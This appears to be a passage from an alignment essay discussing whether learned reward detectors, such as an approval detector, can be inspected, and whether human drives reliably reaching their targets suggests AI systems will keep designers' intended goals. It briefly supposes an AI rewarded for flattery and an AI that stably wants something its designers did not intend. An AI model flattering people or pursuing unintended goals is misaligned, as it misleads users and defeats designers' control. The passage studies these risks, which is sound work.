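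A learned detector of approval should be easier to inspect than a whole model, because it has a single output. Programmers could switch off its training, show it the 40 separating encounters and see when it responds. This test would reveal whether it responds to smiling photographs only if the encounters included one. Programmers would also still have to decide what the target should be, because a detector that responds perfectly to sincere approval might still reward flattery.

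### Do human drives mostly reach their targets?

Optimists can reply that these failures are memorable because they are rare. Most goslings follow a goose, most siblings don't marry, and parents care far more about their children than about dolls. People befriend pen pals and take pride in work that didn't exist a century ago. If blind evolution could manage this with crude detectors, engineers should do better, since they can choose the training data, inspect the result and try again. Some readers of the essay on status went further and took it as a reason to expect AI systems to generally keep the goals their designers give them.

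The success of human drives is good evidence that the mechanism, if it exists, can work in familiar conditions, but weaker evidence that a designer could choose the target. As other readers replied, finding a stable goal in a creature doesn't mean that the process that produced it was directed at that goal. An AI that reliably wanted something its designers hadn't intended would be just as stable.

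People's surroundings also do much to correct or limit their drives. A flatterer may be found out, a person who ignores a friend's suffering may lose the friend, and few people have enough power to make everyone around them smile. Byrnes's optimist points out that ordinary people don't force others into machines that produce bliss, even though sympathy alone might favour it. His pessimist suspects that human culture may eventually drift that way. The optimist replies that culture drifts because nobody is steering it, whereas a single powerful AI could notice the drift and object. Whether it would object depends on what it had learned to take pride in.
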